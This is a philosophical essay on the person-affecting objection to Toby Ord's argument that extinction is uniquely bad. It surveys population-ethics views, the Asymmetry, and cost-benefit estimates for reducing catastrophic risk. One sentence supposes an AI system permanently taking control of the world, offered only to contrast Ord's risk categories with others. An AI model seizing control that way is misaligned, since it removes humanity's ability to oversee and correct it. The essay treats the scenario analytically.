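# The person-affecting objection to Toby Ord's case for preventing extinction

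## Ord's argument from future generations and the premise it needs

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live, and which people. One of its central disputes is whether adding a happy person makes the world better. On a person-affecting view it does not, because an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and a person who never exists cannot be worse off.

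In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped start the effective altruism movement, argues for protecting humanity from existential catastrophe. He defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, either by extinction or by something as permanent, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. He puts the chance of such a catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six. Ord has several reasons for caring about it, but he told the Future of Life Institute's podcast on *The Precipice* (2020) that the scale of what humanity could still become moves him most. Much of that scale comes from the number of people who could live after us, and a person-affecting view gives their absence no weight. The objection therefore disputes how bad extinction would be and does not challenge Ord's probability estimate.

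### The argument in steps

Chapter 2 of the book makes its case in prose, but the argument comes to something like this:

1. If humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live are still to come.
2. Their lives matter as much as ours.
3. Extinction would prevent those lives.
4. So extinction would be far worse than the deaths it causes.

Premise 1 seems safe to accept. About 100 billion people have lived so far. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates that at least 100 trillion more will live in expectation (the average across possible futures, weighted by their probability), even if nobody ever settles beyond Earth.

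Ord supports premise 2 by comparing distance in time to distance in space. If his wife fell ill at a conference in Kenya, he would worry about her no less than if she fell ill at home in Oxford. He also thinks the wellbeing of strangers in Kenya matters as much as that of strangers in Oxford. He allows that people have special duties to family and community, but mere distance does not create or cancel them, and he thinks the same is true of distance in time. Combined with the size of the future, this leads to longtermism, the view that we should be especially concerned with how our actions affect the long-term future.

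Premise 3 is true by definition, but 4 does not follow. The premises concern how many future people there could be and how much each would matter, not whether it is a loss if they never exist. Similarly, a host can believe that every guest deserves an equal share of dinner without having any reason to invite more guests.

The argument therefore needs a further premise, that preventing a good life is a loss even though the person who would have lived it never exists. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, calls a close relative of this premise "the Heart", the claim that each new happy being adds intrinsic value to the world. To show that longtermists rely on it, he supposes that an asteroid will obliterate the Earth in 200 years unless we act. Someone who cared only about making things go well for the people of the far future would have no reason to stop it, since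 there would be no such people if it hit. Longtermists would spend heavily on stopping it, because they want those people to exist. Ord acknowledges this in a passage that Bramble quotes, where he writes that a catastrophe would not kill future people but would "foreclose their very existence".

The extra premise can make a large difference. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses stipulated numbers to describe a donor with $4,500. The donor could give the money to a malaria charity and save one child, who would gain 70 good years, or give it to a charity working on nuclear risk and raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would bring one hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the second donation adds ten lives, or 700 years, in expectation. Without the extra premise, almost none of those 700 years would count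 in the comparison.

### Parfit's two wars

Ord takes his main illustration from his mentor Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) did much to create population ethics. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would think the difference between peace and the 99% war was greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. In Ord's retelling, the 99% war brings on a dark age lasting centuries, but the survivors' descendants rebuild civilization to its old height, which cannot happen if everyone dies.

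This example assumes that 8 billion people are alive today and that a trillion are still to come, which is well below Newberry's figure. If we count only the living, the step from peace to the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and the step from 99% to 100% kills another 80 million, so the first step is 99 times as large as the second. We can also count future people, assuming that the survivors of the 99% war recover and the trillion still get to live. The first step then still means 7.92 billion lives lost, but the second means 80 million plus a trillion, which is about 126 times as many.

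The recovery matters because if the 99% war permanently cut the population to a hundredth of its former size, it would itself wipe out 990 billion of the trillion, and the first step would again be the larger.

The comparison does not clearly support the extra premise, because both wars are so horrible that it is hard to know what one is reacting to. Parfit (2017) gives a better test in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. He imagines that everyone adopts a way of living that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children, so human history ends when they die. Nobody is worse off, yet Parfit thinks this would probably be very much worse than history going on. He calls the principles that imply otherwise "deeply mistaken", though "not obviously mistaken".

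Bramble answers with a case in which humanity, in the far future, reaches a utopia with nothing left to discover or accomplish, and its contented inhabitants unanimously decide to have no children. He finds nothing to regret in this, although it too prevents trillions of happy lives. His second case is a wand that would create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe nobody can ever reach. Choosing not to use it does not seem bad at all. He thinks Parfit's extinctions are terribly sad, and that people mistake the sadness for badness.

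The utopia case is suggestive but inconclusive, because its people have finished everything humanity could do. Someone who thinks extinction is bad because it leaves projects unfinished can agree with Bramble about the utopians and still side with Parfit about the war. The wand is the harder case for Ord, because the only thing at stake is whether more happy beings exist. Anyone committed to the extra premise will have to say that not using the wand is a serious failure.

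### What each view does to the trillion

In a choice between survival and extinction, the trillion future people are merely possible people, because they would exist only if we chose survival. How much their absence matters morally depends on one's view of population ethics.

| View | Whose wellbeing counts | Cost of going from 99% to 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total view | Everyone's, whoever they are and whenever they live | 80 million deaths and a trillion missing lives |
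| Narrow person-affecting view | That of the particular people who exist in both outcomes | 80 million deaths |
| Presentism | That of people alive now | 80 million deaths |
| Necessitarianism | That of people who will exist whatever we choose | 80 million deaths |

On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains. If anything, the ratio of 126 understates the result, because someone who dies in the war loses only the rest of their life, while each of the trillion represents a whole life.

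The other three views agree about extinction but get there by different routes. Presentists ignore the trillion because they are not alive yet, and would ignore them even if their births were certain. Necessitarians ignore them because their existence depends on the choice, but would give full weight to a future person who was going to exist either way. A narrow view compares how the same particular people fare in each of two outcomes and gives no weight to the absence of those who never exist. With only two options this matches necessitarianism. Add a third option in which some of the people never exist, and they still count when a narrow view compares the other two, while necessitarians leave them out altogether. (What such views should do about miserable lives is a further problem, known as the Asymmetry.)

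### The objection at full strength

Jan Narveson gave the objection its slogan in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people" (quoted in Thornley). He had set out the idea behind it in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), where he pointed out that non-existent people are not a special kind of people. Nobody is waiting to be born, and we let nobody down by not creating more people.

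Many person-affecting views start from two claims, which Thornley sets out. The first is that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for some person. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. Together they imply that adding a happy person, with no effect on anyone else, does not make things better. The usual argument for the second claim is that if existing were better for a person, then never existing would be worse for her, but if she never existed there would be no one for it to be worse for. This argument is serious, though some philosophers reject that inference.

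Ordinary judgments about having children support the same conclusion. John Broome describes a couple who could have a child with a good life and decide, for their own sakes, not to. Few people think the couple act wrongly. The common judgment is that they had no reason to create that life, rather than a reason that their own interests outweighed. Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality and says he shares it. An objector can then ask Ord why the absence of a trillion happy children would be a loss if the absence of one is not.

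None of this involves discounting people's wellbeing because they live later, which Ord treats separately. Economists commonly reduce the value of future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. If wellbeing itself were discounted at 5% a year, the entire future would be worth only about twenty times as much as next year. Curing one person's headache a million years from now would also matter more than rescuing a billion people from torment a million years after that. Ord concludes that discounting wellbeing merely because of when it occurs is a misuse of the method.

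An objector can accept all of this. Suppose buried waste will leak in 300 years and kill people who will exist whatever we do. Someone who discounts wellbeing at 5% a year divides the weight of each death by more than two million, while a necessitarian counts each death in full. Now suppose humanity stops having children long before the leak, so nobody is there to be killed. The discounter still counts the missing lives as a loss, though a tiny one, but the necessitarian doesn't count them as a loss at all.

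Most versions of the objection therefore challenge the unstated premise rather than premise 2. Presentism is the exception because it denies that people born later matter now, which makes it the easiest version for Ord to attack. His remarks about distance and time are good, but they do not answer the other versions.

### What Holt finds incomplete

Jim Holt, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 2021, also rejects discounting but calls Ord's case "incomplete." He says it does not fully explain why humanity's disappearance should matter to people living now, or why they should make sacrifices for potential people who will not exist without them.

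Holt's second complaint is about how much to sacrifice. Suppose a century of civilization is worth V. With a one-in-six risk of doom each century, humanity can expect about six more centuries, worth 6V. Halving the risk permanently would make the future worth 12V. Eliminating all the man-made risk would leave a natural risk of one in 10,000 per century and make the future worth 10,000V. The safer the future becomes, the more there is to protect, and Holt sees no stopping point short of bankruptcy. He admits that Ord's actual proposals are reasonable and cheap, but he worries about where the reasoning leads.

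Holt's arithmetic relies on the same unstated premise. Each extra century adds another V only if it is good that there are people to live in it. Without the premise, most of the 10,000V disappears, and so do the unlimited demands. But Holt does not drop the premise. He asks what could motivate the living, and a defender of the total view may reply that a loss can be real whether or not it motivates anyone. Holt's own suggestion comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that much of what people do now would lose its point if they knew humanity would end soon after their deaths. This gives the living a limited stake in the future.

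### Epicurus and the shortened life

Ord considers something close to the objection in the main text. In a passage that Holt quotes, he writes that when he was younger he sometimes found comfort in thinking that "perhaps the outright destruction of humanity would not be bad at all", because nobody would be left to suffer or grieve.

Ord came to see this as a version of an argument from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who held that death is not bad for you because you will not be there to feel it. Ord replies that if he steps into traffic and dies, his life goes worse because it is shorter and has less good in it, even though it contains no additional suffering. Nobody would base a health service or the laws against murder on Epicurus's view. Ord argues that a catastrophe this century would similarly cut humanity's life short, perhaps in its infancy, and that this would be bad even if nobody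 remained to mourn.

This is a good answer to the younger Ord, who thought something could be bad only if somebody was there to feel it, but it does not answer the person-affecting objection. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes the standard account of why death harms people, which is that death is bad for someone to the extent that her life would have been better had she not died then. This account compares two possible lives of one person. The pedestrian exists either way, and is worse off with the shorter life.

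A catastrophe that shortens humanity's life makes the people it kills worse off, but everyone already counts them. According to the objector, the trillion people who would have lived later are not worse off, because they never exist. The only remaining candidate is humanity itself, but saying that its life goes worse with fewer generations assumes that missing generations are a loss, which the objector denies.

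Ord could reply that humanity has interests beyond those of its members. The chapter invites readers to think of humanity as a single agent, much as people talk about the interests of a nation, but it presents this as a useful way to think and says that humanity is not an individual. Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) offers a more developed position, on which the reason to keep humanity going is that humanity is valuable in itself. Frick offers this as an alternative to counting additional happy lives. Such a reason may be weighty, but it doesn't imply that extinction is a thousand times worse if it prevents a trillion future lives rather than a billion.

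### One ground out of five

The future is only one of the places where Ord looks for reasons to care about existential risk. There are five in all:

- the present, because a catastrophe would kill billions of people now alive;
- the future, because it would prevent all the lives and achievements still to come;
- the past, because each generation inherits the work of those before it and owes it to them to pass it on;
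- civilizational virtue, because a humanity that gambles with its whole future is imprudent and impatient, as a reckless adolescent is;
- cosmic significance, because humans may be the only beings in the universe able to tell right from wrong and act on it.

The person-affecting objection applies directly only to the argument from future generations, and within it only to the value of the missing lives. Neither a duty to one's ancestors nor a charge of recklessness depends on whether unborn people lose anything. The argument from cosmic significance is less secure, because someone who thinks that nothing can be worse unless it is worse for somebody will question whether an empty universe is worse for anyone.

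Still, the objection applies to the argument that supplied the trillion future lives. The deaths of everyone alive would be an unprecedented horror, and betraying one's ancestors would be a grave wrong, but neither makes Parfit's step from 99% killed to 100% killed 126 times as large as his step from peace to 99% killed.

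## Ord's defence of future people and the dispute over the Asymmetry

Ord answers the person-affecting objection in a few sentences of *The Precipice* and leaves the details to an appendix, because he expects few readers to want them. He makes three replies. First, views that give no weight to the absence of future people have trouble explaining why we should not spoil the future, for instance by polluting it. Second, they cannot explain why we have strong reason to avoid a terrible future. Third, all but the most implausible of them still imply that we should prevent an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, which most extinction threats could also cause. Person-affecting views vary, though, so a reply that refutes one may not refute another.

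### Spoiling the future

Suppose a government lets a polluting industry expand, which makes people now alive a little richer but makes life much harder for people two centuries from now. The policy probably harms none of those later people, though it seems obvious that it does. Who exists depends on which couples meet and exactly when they conceive. A policy that changes where people work and what they can afford changes those things too, and after enough generations hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. If the people living with the pollution still have lives worth living, the policy has not made them worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

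Suppose the industry leads to a billion people with a wellbeing of 40 each, and that without it a different billion would have lived at 90. On the total view, the industry causes a loss of 50 billion in wellbeing. On a narrow view there is no loss, because none of these people exist in both outcomes. Necessitarians and presentists agree, since the former count only people who will exist whatever we choose and the latter count only people who already exist.

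Ord's reply works well against all three. It also undercuts most of what a necessitarian could say about buried waste that leaks in 300 years, because the existence of nearly all the victims depends on what we do.

A defender of the narrow view can try to accept this result. The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, is unsure that it is a mistake. Following David Boonin, he imagines someone creating a horse with the modest wellbeing of a good horse's life when they could have created a happier human. This seems unobjectionable, although it would be objectionable to hold an existing human down to the horse's level. So it sometimes matters whether the worse-off individual could have been better off. The point is fair for horses, but it does little to make the result acceptable in the case of a billion people with bad lungs.

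The better response is to adopt a wide person-affecting view, which pairs up different people across outcomes and treats each pair as if it were one person. Thornley illustrates this with a choice between creating Healthy, with a wellbeing of 100, and creating someone else, Unhealthy, with a wellbeing of 1. Narrow views permit either, while wide views require us to create Healthy. In the pollution case, a wide view pairs each person in one group of a billion with someone in the other. Each pair has a shortfall of 50, so the wide view gives the same verdict as the total view.

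A wide view still differs from Ord's on extinction. When one outcome has more people than the other, the extra people have no partners in the smaller outcome, and their happiness gives us no reason to create them. If humanity dies out, none of the trillion people who could have followed has a partner. A wide view can therefore imply that pollution is wrong while giving no weight to those trillion people.

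If existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, creating Healthy is not better for anyone than creating Unhealthy. An objector who adopts the wide view therefore has to loosen the principle that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, a principle that gave the objection much of its appeal.

### Terrible futures

Thornley describes a woman, Nikita, who imposes a small burden on some people to prevent a huge number of others from coming into existence with awful lives. If the wellbeing of extra people counts for nothing, good or bad, then only the small burden counts and she acts wrongly, which is very hard to believe. The problem comes from the usual argument that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, since a similar argument shows that it cannot be worse for them either.

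Ord's reply is decisive against views like this, but most recent person-affecting theories avoid the problem by adopting the Asymmetry. According to Jeff McMahan, who named it in 1981, the fact that a person's life would be worse than no life at all is a strong moral reason not to create them, but the fact that it would be worth living provides "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" to create them.

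It is not obvious why the two cases should differ. Narveson argued that a miserable child has a justified complaint against whoever created her, while a happy child who never exists cannot complain. Timothy Sprigge answered that, by the same standard, a happy child who does exist has reason to be grateful. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), Frick suggests that our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existing. He compares this to promising, where we have reason to keep the promises we make but no reason to make promises just to keep them.

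### Whether the Asymmetry favours extinction

The Asymmetry may have the implausible implication that we should let humanity end. Suppose survival would bring a thousand future people, 990 with a wellbeing of +50 and ten with −20. On the total view, survival adds 49,500 − 200 = 49,300. If we count only the bad lives, survival scores −200 and extinction scores 0, so extinction seems better. This problem is general, because any realistic future will contain some people whose lives are not worth living.

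Some versions of the Asymmetry do have this consequence. Thomas discusses the Harm Minimization View, which Michael McDermott proposed in 1982. On this view, the harm to a person is how much better off she could have been, never existing counts as a wellbeing of zero, and we should choose the option with the least total harm. Creating the thousand causes 200 units of harm, and creating nobody causes none. Even if every future life were good, it would be wrong on this view for the present generation to make the slightest sacrifice to keep humanity going.

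Mogensen argues that the Asymmetry does not by itself imply that extinction would be better. The argument for extinction also relies on what Frick calls the decomposition principle, which says that a change that is bad in one respect and neutral in every other must be bad overall. People who accept the Asymmetry have good reason to reject this principle, even though it sounds like simple arithmetic.

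If an extra good life is neutral, the world with the extra person must be neither better nor worse than the world without him, and also not exactly as good. If the two worlds were exactly as good, then adding a man with a wellbeing of 5 would be as good as adding the same man with a wellbeing of 6, but the second is better.

Mogensen's argument uses three people, but it carries over to the thousand:

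1. Imagine a middling future in which the same thousand people all live at +1. All these lives are worth living, so extinction is not better than this future.
2. Now compare the middling future with the original one. In the original, 990 people have 49 more each, or 48,510 in all, and ten have 21 less each, or 210 in all. The original future is better.
3. If extinction were better than the original future, it would also have to be better than the middling one. It isn't, so extinction is not better than the original future.

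The main worry is the second step. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness for 990 people makes up for ten lives of misery will reject it, and may well favour extinction. But that claim about suffering is not part of the Asymmetry.

This result helps Ord less than it seems to. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can cancel out bad things, and Mogensen points out that it can cancel out good things too. Suppose one person could live alone at wellbeing level 5, or live at 6 alongside someone else at 1. The second outcome adds a benefit and a neutral life, so it ought to be better than the first. But it is worse than a third outcome in which both people live at 5, and neutrality implies that the third outcome is no better than the first. So the second outcome is no better than the first either.

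Ord could try to accept the Asymmetry and still argue that extinction would be worse for other reasons, such as the unfinished projects of past generations. Mogensen warns that the neutrality of the extra future lives could cancel out these values as well.

### Thomas's theory of risky choices

We can change the probability of extinction, usually by sacrificing something, but we never choose between certain extinction and a known list of lives. Thomas sets out to develop a version of the Asymmetry that applies to choices under this kind of uncertainty.

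Thomas starts with a possible child who will almost certainly have a wellbeing of 100 but has a tiny chance of −1. A rule that minimizes expected harm forbids creating her, because only the bad outcome counts as harm. Since any child might have a bad life, the rule would forbid having children. He proposes instead that creating people whose lives are good in expectation is permissible but not required.

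Three principles extend this to whole populations. Two choices call for the same verdict if each person faces the same chances in both. They also call for the same verdict if, however things turn out, the same number of people have each level of wellbeing in both, whoever they are. And replacing every person with the same number of copies doesn't change the verdict. Thomas proves that, given these principles, the verdicts on choices involving only one person determine the verdicts on all other risky choices. A single child with a 99% chance of +50 and a 1% chance of −20 has an expected wellbeing of 49.3. If we may create her, we may also bring about the thousand.

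Thomas captures this with the idea of offsetting, on which good lives can cancel reasons against an option but cannot give a reason in its favour. The ten bad lives give us a reason of strength 200 against survival. The 49,500 units of good cancel that reason, but the surplus gives us no reason for survival. If the good lives had added up to only 150 units, a reason of strength 50 against survival would have remained.

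Versions of the theory differ over what good lives can offset. Suppose survival also leaves the living 100 units worse off. On soft views the good lives offset this loss too, so survival is still permissible, but on hard views they can offset only the bad extra lives, so survival becomes wrong.

Comparing options two at a time can also lead in a circle. Suppose Adam could live alone at welfare level 100, live with Eve and Cain with everyone at 105, or live at 95 with Eve and Cain at 125. On a hard view, we should choose the second option over the first because Adam gains 5, the third over the second because the three of them gain a total of 30, and the first over the third because Adam again gains 5. Thomas borrows a rule from voting theory, called beatpath, which ranks options using chains of such comparisons, with each chain only as strong as its weakest link. Here it rules out only the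 second option.

Thomas then considers a status quo that will probably lead to a great future of 10<sup>20</sup> people. There is a small chance of extinction, and an equally small chance of a drab future with just as many people, whose lives are on average barely worth living. With the same sacrifice, we could replace either the chance of extinction or the chance of the drab future with a chance of the great future. He sets the numbers so that, on the total view, either improvement is permissible but doing nothing is not.

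Thomas's two soft views, one narrow and one wide, agree with the total view in this case. His two hard views require us to improve the drab future. None of the four requires us to remove the risk of extinction, and Thomas thinks it would be hard to adjust the case so that any of them did.

More surprisingly, none of the four views permits doing nothing. This partly depends on his assumption that the bad lives in the drab future outweigh the burden on the living. He also tentatively rejects a variant of the narrow, hard view that would require us to do nothing. Still, someone can accept the Asymmetry and think the long-term future enormously important, though she loses Ord's reason for making extinction the central concern.

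### Roberts's reply to McMahan

McMahan questioned the Asymmetry in the paper in which he named it. In 2024 he went further and tried to explain why extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes, an explanation that requires counting the absence of happy people as a loss. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025), the philosopher Melinda Roberts rejects two of his arguments against the Asymmetry.

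The first appeals to parity. If the misery a child would suffer is a reason not to create her, then the happiness a child would enjoy should be a reason to create her. Roberts agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, and even that never existing can be a loss to them. But she thinks that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. On this view, the miserable child's loss counts because she exists in the outcome where she is worse off, but the happy child's loss does not, because she is worse off only in the outcome where she never exists.

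This comes close to restating the Asymmetry, and Roberts claims only that McMahan cannot assume her principle is false without begging the question. She seems right, and she also offers some support for the principle. If you leave the kitten in your hands to suffer, she argues, you cannot make up for it by creating twenty happy kittens. But someone who gives new lives a small weight could agree and still care about a trillion future people.

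McMahan's other argument concerns a distant planet we could populate with a very large number of people, most of them happy and a small proportion miserable. If the happy lives count for nothing, it seems we must leave the planet empty. McMahan finds this unacceptable and rejects the Asymmetry.

Roberts agrees that we may populate the planet, but denies that the happy lives balance out the miserable ones. Each possible person has a very good chance of a good life and a small chance of a bad one. Parents may take such a gamble on behalf of an existing child if the odds are good enough, so we may take it for each future person.

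Roberts's answer resembles Thomas's, but it depends more on not knowing who the unlucky people will be. If a test could identify them in advance, their own prospects would be terrible, and appealing to everyone else's good prospects would be the kind of balancing she rejects. Thomas can allow for this case because, on his view, good lives offset bad ones, whoever lives them. Roberts also thinks the populated planet would be a worse outcome than the empty one, even though choosing it is permissible. Mogensen's argument implies that it need not be worse.

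McMahan faces a dilemma that also applies to Ord's argument. Roberts quotes it from the end of McMahan's paper. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, then the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe. If the reason to create a happy person is strong, then we have a duty to have children far more often than most people will accept.

Thornley raises a different objection to person-affecting views by imagining that people could split in two like amoebae. If the new branches count as extra people, these views can imply that we should pass up a split that would benefit the person who divides. If the branches do not count as extra people, the views can require huge sacrifices to create more of them, much as the total view requires sacrifices to create more people.

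### Collapse in place of extinction

In his remaining reply, Ord grants the objector's theory but denies that it changes much. If civilization collapsed for good, there would still be future people for the objector to worry about. Since most things that could cause extinction could also cause such a collapse, Ord concludes that "there is not much practical difference" between the views.

The non-identity problem is an obstacle here too. The people living after the collapse would not be the people who would have lived if civilization had survived. If their lives were worth living, then on a narrow person-affecting view, nobody would be worse off. Ord's reply has the best chance of succeeding on a wide view, where the collapse would count as a loss.

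Michael Aird likes the book and shares Ord's priorities, but in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* he gives three reasons to think that Ord overstates this point. One is that the stakes are far smaller on a wide view. Suppose that a trillion people would live at a welfare level of 60 if civilization survived, and that after a permanent collapse only ten billion would ever live, at a level of 20. On the total view, the loss is 59.8 trillion. On a wide view, each of the ten billion is paired with one of the trillion, and each pair has a shortfall of 40, so the loss is 400 billion, about 150 times less.

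That loss is still greater than if 8 billion living people each lost 40 units, so there is still a serious reason to prevent a collapse. Aird is worried about priorities. Work on existential risk has less predictable effects than work on global health or animal welfare, and its enormous stakes are supposed to make up for this.

Aird also guesses that most lives after a collapse would be roughly neutral or somewhat good. If so, a narrow view with the Asymmetry gives no reason to object to the collapse on behalf of future people. It would give reason to object to a dystopia, such as the permanent worldwide tyranny that Ord describes earlier in the chapter. But a pandemic that could kill everyone could easily wreck civilization, and it is much less clear that it could lead to a permanent tyranny. A wide view avoids this criticism, because on that view the shortfall matters even when the lives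 are good.

Finally, Aird suspects that a collapsed civilization would either recover or die out within thousands of years. Ord gives reasons to expect recovery. Civilization has arisen independently at least seven times, and survivors would have livestock, crops and ruins full of metal that is already smelted. The more likely recovery is, the fewer extinction threats also threaten permanent collapse. If the survivors died out instead, most of the loss would again be lives that never began. A dark age of a few thousand years would be bad for many generations, and a wide view would count that, but it falls well short of the permanent ruin Ord has in mind.

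So a wide view that includes the Asymmetry can answer Ord's objections about pollution and terrible futures, but it supports only part of his position on collapse. Against this view, he has to fall back on the more direct claim that any theory indifferent between humanity's extinction and its flourishing for billions of years is highly suspect on its face.

Thornley describes a case in which the present generation will live wonderful lives whatever happens, but later generations will exist only if one person endures the small pain of scratching a finger. If only wellbeing matters, hard views forbid the scratch, however many wonderful lives depend on it, while soft views permit it but do not require it. An objector can accept these verdicts, but they are a lot to accept for the sake of neutrality about creating happy people.

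## The case from people now alive: Ord, Shulman and Thornley

Someone who is neutral about creating happy people can still care a great deal about the people a catastrophe would kill. Ord himself writes in *The Precipice* that "there is already a strong moral case just from the immediate effects". If a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic wiped out humanity in the next hundred years, it could cut short some 7 billion lives. Even a presentist can agree that this would be the worst event in human history.

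Ord concedes that extinction need not involve any early deaths, since everyone could choose not to have children. He replies that the risks we face are far less peaceful. That is true, but it means this part of his case is about mass death rather than extinction itself. It gives no reason to regret the end of history in Parfit's case, where the last generation live long lives and have no children.

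How much we should do about the immediate effects depends on how likely they are and what it would cost to prevent them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley try to work this out for the United States, using the test its government already applies to road safety and pollution.

### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take most of their risk figures from Ord, who gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion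 people, a global catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years.

The proposed measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. The itemized costs come to about $320 billion over the decade, and Shulman and Thornley allow for $400 billion. They judge that together these measures would cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75% or lower.

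To compare lives with dollars, they use the value of a statistical life, the sum a government assigns to saving one expected life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, then together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies estimate the figure mainly from the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley start with $7 million, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used in 2021. The calculation then goes as follows:

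1. Cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 points cuts each American's risk of death by five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Suppose the government pays all the costs now and gets all the benefits in ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the $1.27 trillion to $646 billion.
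5. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share is about $517 billion.

The package passes the test even on the last figure, which excludes benefits to future generations and to anyone outside the United States. Ord would object to discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later, but here discounting only makes the test harder to pass.

Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than 5 times the costs. If we also use the department's main 2021 figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

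### Testing the inputs

The reduction in risk is the weakest input. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking us to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ in the ways we are uncertain about. They claim that their measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. Imagining these worlds makes their judgement easier to understand but provides no evidence for it.

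The value of a statistical life is firmer, and it has risen. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department has kept up to date, now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Here is how the result changes with the inputs, holding the cost at $400 billion:

| Cut in ten-year risk | Value per life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
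| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8 trillion | 20 |
| 0.1 points | $14.2 million | 7% | $1.3 trillion | 3.3 |
| 0.01 points | $14.2 million | 3% | $190 billion | 0.5 |

With the current value of a life, the package still passes if the measures are only a third as effective as the cautious estimate. If they are a tenth as effective, it fails even at the lower discount rate.

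According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the Biden administration replaced the 3% and 7% discount rates with a single rate of 2% in 2023, and President Trump then ordered a return to the earlier guidance. The rates in the table are therefore official again.

The calculation of benefits doesn't use the 1.85% figure from Ord's risk estimates, which serves only to make a cut of 0.1 percentage points believable. The measures need to remove about one-eighteenth of the risk if Ord is right, but would need to remove half of it if the true risk were 0.2% per decade. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of 80 experts whose median estimate was a 6% chance of extinction this century. That is roughly 0.6% per decade, so the measures would have to remove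 about a sixth of it, though extinction is a narrower category than global catastrophe.

Ord's categories also differ from Shulman and Thornley's. An AI system that permanently took control of the world without killing billions of people would be an existential catastrophe for Ord, but not a global catastrophe for them. Treating his 10% for AI as a risk of mass death may therefore overstate the danger to the living. On the other hand, his 3% for pandemics leaves out any that would kill 5 billion people but allow humanity to recover. The nuclear figure is also uncertain. It is based on the assumption that a full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion people, but Shulman expects a less severe nuclear winter than the estimate behind that assumption. He and Thornley still expect deaths in the billions.

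A footnote contains a better argument for the pandemic measures. Economists have put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad seem to happen about once a century, so the annual risk is about 1%. Cutting it by a fifth, to 0.8%, would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year and make up more than 90% of the itemized budget. The risk of another pandemic like COVID-19 can therefore justify most of the spending, without any forecast of an unprecedented disaster.

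This supports spending the money, but we can't infer much from the package as a whole about whether the nuclear and AI measures are worthwhile, since a few good items can make up for a bad one. Those measures are cheap, at $10 billion each over the decade, but they need to pass the test on their own.

### A second estimate, for AI alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a separate calculation for AI. He begins with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

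We should not spend that much unless it would actually eliminate the risk. In Jones's model, a person who cares only about their own life should spend a share *s* of income on reducing the risk, where

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low figure. He takes the risk to be 1% and the value of a remaining life to be 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.018, so it would be worth spending about 1.8% of GDP on AI risk each year, even if future generations are given no weight.

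Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the inputs. Gilson (2026) reports for Stanford's business school that the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP but was zero in about a third of the simulations. In those cases the risk was negligible or spending did little to reduce it.

One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley set aside at most $10 billion for AI over a decade. Both calculations imply that concern for the living can justify spending far more than governments do now. But both use the same method to value lives, and both rest on little evidence about what the money would achieve, so the fact that they reach the same conclusion does not make the effect of the spending any less uncertain.

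### Whether the longtermist argument overshoots

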